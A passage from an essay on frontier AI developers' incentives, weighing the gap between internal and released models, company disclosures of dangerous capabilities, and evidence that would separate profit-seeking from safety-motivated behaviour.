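The four-month gap is between models that outsiders can use. If closed developers also keep systems internal for three to nine months before release, as Kokotajlo guessed, and open developers release theirs at once, the real gap is seven to thirteen months.

A profit-maximiser should disclose its internal capability only if its rivals must too. A developer that wants to protect the public may disclose even if its rivals don't, and one that sees little danger may not consider disclosure at all.

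OpenAI disclosed Astra's possible danger on August 7 and began to release the model 27 days later, on September 3. The full gap between building and releasing it must have been longer, because OpenAI had to build the model before it could test it. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the government it would delay the release. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had produced a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

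Both companies revealed more than the simplest version of the profit account predicts. But a company that publishes a frightening result also advertises itself, to customers and investors as having something powerful and to regulators as behaving responsibly. It also avoids the awkwardness of being found later to have hidden such a danger. The developers chose what to reveal and when, and a rival could not work out from either announcement how capable the company's best system was overall.

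Some information about unreleased models has come from staff. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this in his essay.

If those employees are right, the gap is probably growing. A developer that holds back releases but continues its research widens the gap by up to a month every month. As in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain. Holding back a dangerous model may therefore protect the public from that model but also make a race harder to stop. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's could remove much of this side effect. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September and OpenAI promised to match it, so both have offered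 more than a developer would if it only wanted a rule for others. Whether rivals learn anything will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Dated internal estimates of risk would be the most useful evidence. If a developer had correctly put the chance of a disaster at 10% and gone ahead, it would have known the risk it was taking. If it had given each of ten training runs a 1% chance of a serious incident and three of them had one, that would be strong evidence that it had been too optimistic. If its estimates were right and the runs were independent, the chance of three or more incidents would be about 1 in 9,000. Evaluators inside the companies could record such estimates before each run and publish them once they no longer helped competitors.

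We would learn more about a developer's aims if it held back even when doing so meant losing its lead. Anthropic has to decide in January 2027 whether to start pre-training. If it waits longer while Google and others take its customers, profit becomes a less convincing explanation for the delay, especially if the company has no security flaw that threatens its business. If it starts on time, we learn less, because a developer that wants to prevent a catastrophe may also hurry when it thinks its rivals are more dangerous. We would need to know how dangerous it thought those rivals were and whether it had any evidence.

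It is easier to test whether a developer is racing because it distrusts its rivals. If evaluators confirmed that one leading developer had stopped training more capable models, a competitor that had raced only out of distrust should slow down too. If it didn't, it must see less danger, want something it couldn't get by stopping, or still doubt that the stop would last. Statements of support like those made in September can't provide this test, because a developer gains when its rivals slow down, whatever its motives.

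A change in which developer leads would test the predictions about openness. If Xiaomi or DeepSeek took the lead and soon stopped releasing weights, its earlier openness would look like a strategy for a company that was behind. If it kept releasing the weights of its best models for a year or two while it led, its openness would need another explanation, perhaps its founder's beliefs or the other products it sells.
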